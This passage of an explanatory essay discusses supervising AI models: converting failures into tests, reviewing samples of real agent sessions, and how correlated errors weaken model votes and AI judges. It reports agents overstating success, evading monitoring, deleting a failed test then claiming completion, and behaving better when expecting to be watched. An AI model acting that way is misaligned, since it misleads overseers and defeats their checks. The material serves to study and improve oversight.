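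Developers can also turn real failures into tests. OpenAI did this after the incidents that led it to pause its model in July, and reported that improvement on these tests led to safer behavior in real use. That is better evidence than a higher test score alone, because it shows whether the improvement carries over.

### Reviewing the work afterwards

A supervisor can also let the model do real work and check a sample later. As with sampling after commitment, the model has no planted test to recognize. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents for the research group Transluce. About 2% contained severe cases of overstating success, and about 2% contained severe cases of evading monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a software test it had failed to convert, then reported that the conversion was complete.

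Reviewing an agent's work afterward can't prevent the harm it finds. Sarmenta's supervisor could discard a caught worker's results before using them, but an agent may already have deleted a file or sent a message. Review is also less reliable if the model behaves well only where it expects someone to be watching. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies, so it was rare but not confined to tests. To review a representative sample, the supervisor has to include all kinds of use, even work the model might expect nobody to check.

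Outside evaluators usually can't run either check, because real conversations are private. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence is often available only to the companies that built the models. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

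Another option is to give outside evaluators access to a developer's own tests and data. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week trial in which some Transluce staff would work at OpenAI. They would examine how well the company's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and attempts to exploit the scoring, and publish an independent assessment.

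## Asking several AI models and comparing their answers

Known-answer tests need someone who knows the right answer. If nobody does, a supervisor can go back to replication and use several AI models as the workers. Replication depends on independent errors, but models trained on largely the same text may give the same wrong answer without colluding.

### What shared errors do to a vote

Suppose three models answer yes/no questions and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time by Sarmenta's voting formula. Now suppose that all three always give the same answer on half the questions and err independently on the rest. The majority is then wrong 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10.4% = 15.2% of the time. If they give the same answer on every question, the second and third models add nothing and the error rate stays at 20%.

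| How the models err | Majority is wrong | Models disagree | A unanimous answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10.4% | 48% of questions | 1.5% |
| As one on half the questions | 15.2% | 24% of questions | 13.7% |
| Always as one | 20% | never | 20% |

Shared errors reduce the reliability of unanimous answers much more than that of the vote as a whole. The models agree more often in the second row than in the first, but their unanimous answers are about nine times as likely to be wrong.

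Adding models doesn't solve the problem. In the second row, even a thousand models would be wrong 10% of the time, because on half the questions they amount to a single model. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a similar minimum error rate for a more general kind of correlated error.

### How often models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one run by Stanford with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the other by Hugging Face with 349 models and 12,032 questions. Each Stanford question has three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time, but the models agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions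 have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so random choice is a low baseline for judging how often models agree. But whatever the cause of the agreement, two matching wrong answers still make up a quorum of two, so the supervisor would accept them. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between one model from Google and another from a company called Writer. Yet the two gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, so a supervisor who used both would have gained almost nothing from the second.

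Models can agree on wrong answers even more often when the questions are specialized. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

More accurate models also shared more of their errors in Kim and colleagues' data, even when they came from different developers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same with a measure called CAPA, which corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of questions by chance, so plain agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. CAPA is

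(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. The result is 0 if the models agree only as often as chance predicts, and higher if they make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA rose with accuracy.

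Newer models show the pattern too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 decide which of two responses was better, using 400 pairs with a known preference. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means errors coincide only by chance and 1 means the models always fail on the same pairs. The second row of the illustration, where the models always give the same answer on half the questions, has a correlation of 0.5, so it is not an extreme case. Five smaller models, which were right about 66% of the time, had a correlation of only 0.20.

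### One model, one developer or several

Asking one model repeatedly is the cheapest way to get several answers, but it gives the least independent ones. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured an error correlation of 0.80 between samples from one model and 0.42 between six different models of similar accuracy.

Taking a majority vote among repeated samples removes occasional slips, but as *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains, the vote tends toward whatever answer the model gives most often. If a model answers a particular yes/no question correctly 40% of the time, a vote among three samples is right 35% of the time, and a vote among 25 samples only 15%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that, for small models, voting among 64 samples was less accurate than taking a single sample on most problems in a hard science benchmark.

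Voting works better when the wrong answers differ from one another. If a model is right 40% of the time and its other answers are all different, the correct answer can still win the vote. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) describes this case for open-ended problems. But letting a model reason before it answers may reduce this advantage. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models and collected 74,944 samples. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on.

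Different models from one developer are much more independent than repeated samples. Going to several developers adds surprisingly little:

| Measurement | Error correlation, same developer | Error correlation, different developers |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed and fairly easy questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models as judges | 0.40 | 0.42 |

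Kim and colleagues likewise found that a shared developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only 2 percentage points on the Stanford leaderboard and 7 on the other. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers and found that the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the closest pair.

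The average rate of shared wrong answers hides large differences between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) gives four examples from a science test, with rates from 0.021 to 0.465. A supervisor therefore learns more by measuring how often the models it plans to use share wrong answers than by counting their developers.

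Hossain and colleagues found that errors were least correlated between strong and weak models, at 0.07. But weak models make more errors. A vote among six leading models and the five smaller ones was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote among only GPT, Claude and Grok. But on a second set of questions, about safety, the eleven-model panel did better, by 71.3% to 68.0%.

### When every model is wrong

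A supervisor also needs to know how often all the models fail together, because a vote can't pick a right answer that no model gave. Correlations between pairs of models don't show this. Suppose three models each miss 20 of 100 yes/no questions, and any two of them both miss four. Chance would produce the same overlap, so every pairwise correlation is zero. If all three models miss the same four questions, the majority is wrong on those four, and the vote is unanimous each time. If each pair instead misses a different four, the majority is wrong on 12, but one model gives the right answer each time.

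Chen tested 67 models from 21 developers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The 5.2% estimate is based on only 17 problems, some of which may have had faulty answer keys.

The form of the question also matters. Chen gave a set of models 79 science questions as multiple choice, and for each question at least one model chose the right answer. When the models had to write their own answers, there were ten questions that none of them got right. With four options and dozens of models, some model will often guess right even if none can work out the answer.

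### When one model judges another

Many developers use one model to grade another's answers. Without an answer key, this is replication with two workers, and it fails in the same way, because the grader accepts any mistake it would have made itself.

Kim and colleagues tested this by grading each model against a judge's own answers instead of the correct ones. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer, and underrated models more accurate than itself. To see why, suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a weaker model answers 60. They both miss 15, and on nine of those they give the same wrong answer, which is the 60% rate from the Stanford leaderboard. The weaker model matches the judge on 55 right answers and nine wrong ones, so it scores 64. A perfect model would score only 80, because it would be marked wrong on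 the 20 questions the judge misses. The gap between the weaker model and the perfect one is really 40 points, but it is only 16 under the judge's grading.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's written answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on multiple choice and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

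Across all the models, similarity to the judge had an average correlation of 0.84 with the judge's scores. Much of that reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They don't claim to have shown that similarity causes the higher marks, which would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable. Still, choosing a judge from another company is not enough to make its marks independent.

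### Voting or using the best model

Voting among models that share errors often doesn't beat using one good model. Kohli's nine models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Across 1,000 items, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. If the models had erred independently, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. On a second dataset, the panel scored 77.7% and the best single model 84.2%.

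The standard way to express this loss is to convert n correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones,

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation. With nine models and an r of 0.391, this gives 2.2. However many models the supervisor adds at that correlation, the number never exceeds 1/0.391, or about 2.6. It describes how precisely the votes measure an average error rate, so it can't be used to predict the accuracy of the vote. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy hardly helped Kohli's panel.

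In other tests too, a vote among models usually failed to beat the best single model. On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%. Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested all 4,060 possible trios of 30 models and found that the vote beat the best member in only 10% of them. In every trio, another member correctly answered some questions that the best one missed, but the vote usually failed to select those answers. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found that a second model could improve on a weaker model's majority answer, but did not show that this was better than using the better model alone.

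These comparisons are somewhat unfair to voting, because they assume that the supervisor knows which model is best. When Donghwan Kim used half the questions to choose the best model in each trio and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won in 19% of trios. Voting also does better when the models are similarly accurate. In Chen's test of such models, three different models beat three samples from the best one by 2.7 percentage points on average.

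### Using disagreement to direct expert checks

Replication is much easier to justify if the supervisor treats a disagreement as a reason to look more closely. When two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong, and the supervisor can tell this without an expert.

In Kohli's data, all nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and those answers were right 90.9% of the time. On the other 681, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. The panel therefore made about 280 errors, about 251 of them on items where at least one model dissented. An expert who checked those 681 items could correct 90% of the panel's errors and raise its accuracy from 72% to about 97%. Checking 681 items chosen at random would catch only about 191 errors. But the expert would still have to check about two thirds of the items.

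Comparing models can take less computation than asking for a second answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a method in which a second model only reads the first model's answer, and the supervisor measures how unlikely the answer's words are under the second model. The supervisor sends unlikely answers to a person or a more demanding check.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a faulty translation that had already passed as acceptable. The developers discovered the error when they tried a second model to save money and it behaved differently on the same piece of work.

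Replication also protects against a single very bad worker, but workers can also make the same mistake. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defense program. This time AI agents wrote the programs, and 48 versions passed the entry test. In a million test cases, there were 429 on which at least two programs failed, compared with 115 expected if their errors were independent. Many agents had made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

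Even so, voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the single-program failures came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and the other two programs in its trios outvoted it on nearly all of them. Voting was much less effective against shared mistakes, and the worst trios still failed 419 times.

### What agreement can establish

Agreement between models is good evidence against an isolated fault, such as an unlucky sample or a provider that has damaged its copy of a model. It is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because models that share a misconception will also agree.

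Without knowing the right answers, the supervisor can't tell these cases apart by counting how often the models agree. In the second row of the illustration, the three models agree on 76% of questions, and 13.7% of their unanimous answers are wrong. Three independent models that are each wrong 8.8% of the time would also agree on 76% of questions, but fewer than 0.1% of their unanimous answers would be wrong.

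An expert can settle this by checking a random sample of the unanimous answers as well as the disputed ones. If 13.7% of the unanimous answers are wrong, checking 20 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share before relying on their consensus.

An answer that nearly all models choose is sometimes right even when the answer key marks it wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same supposedly wrong option. In six of them, the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. The models' agreement was a good reason to recheck the key, but only a person who worked through the question could decide whether the key was right.

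If no expert can judge the answers, the supervisor cannot measure how many errors the models share. Goel and colleagues expect this to become more common, because more capable models make mistakes that are harder for people to spot and more alike.
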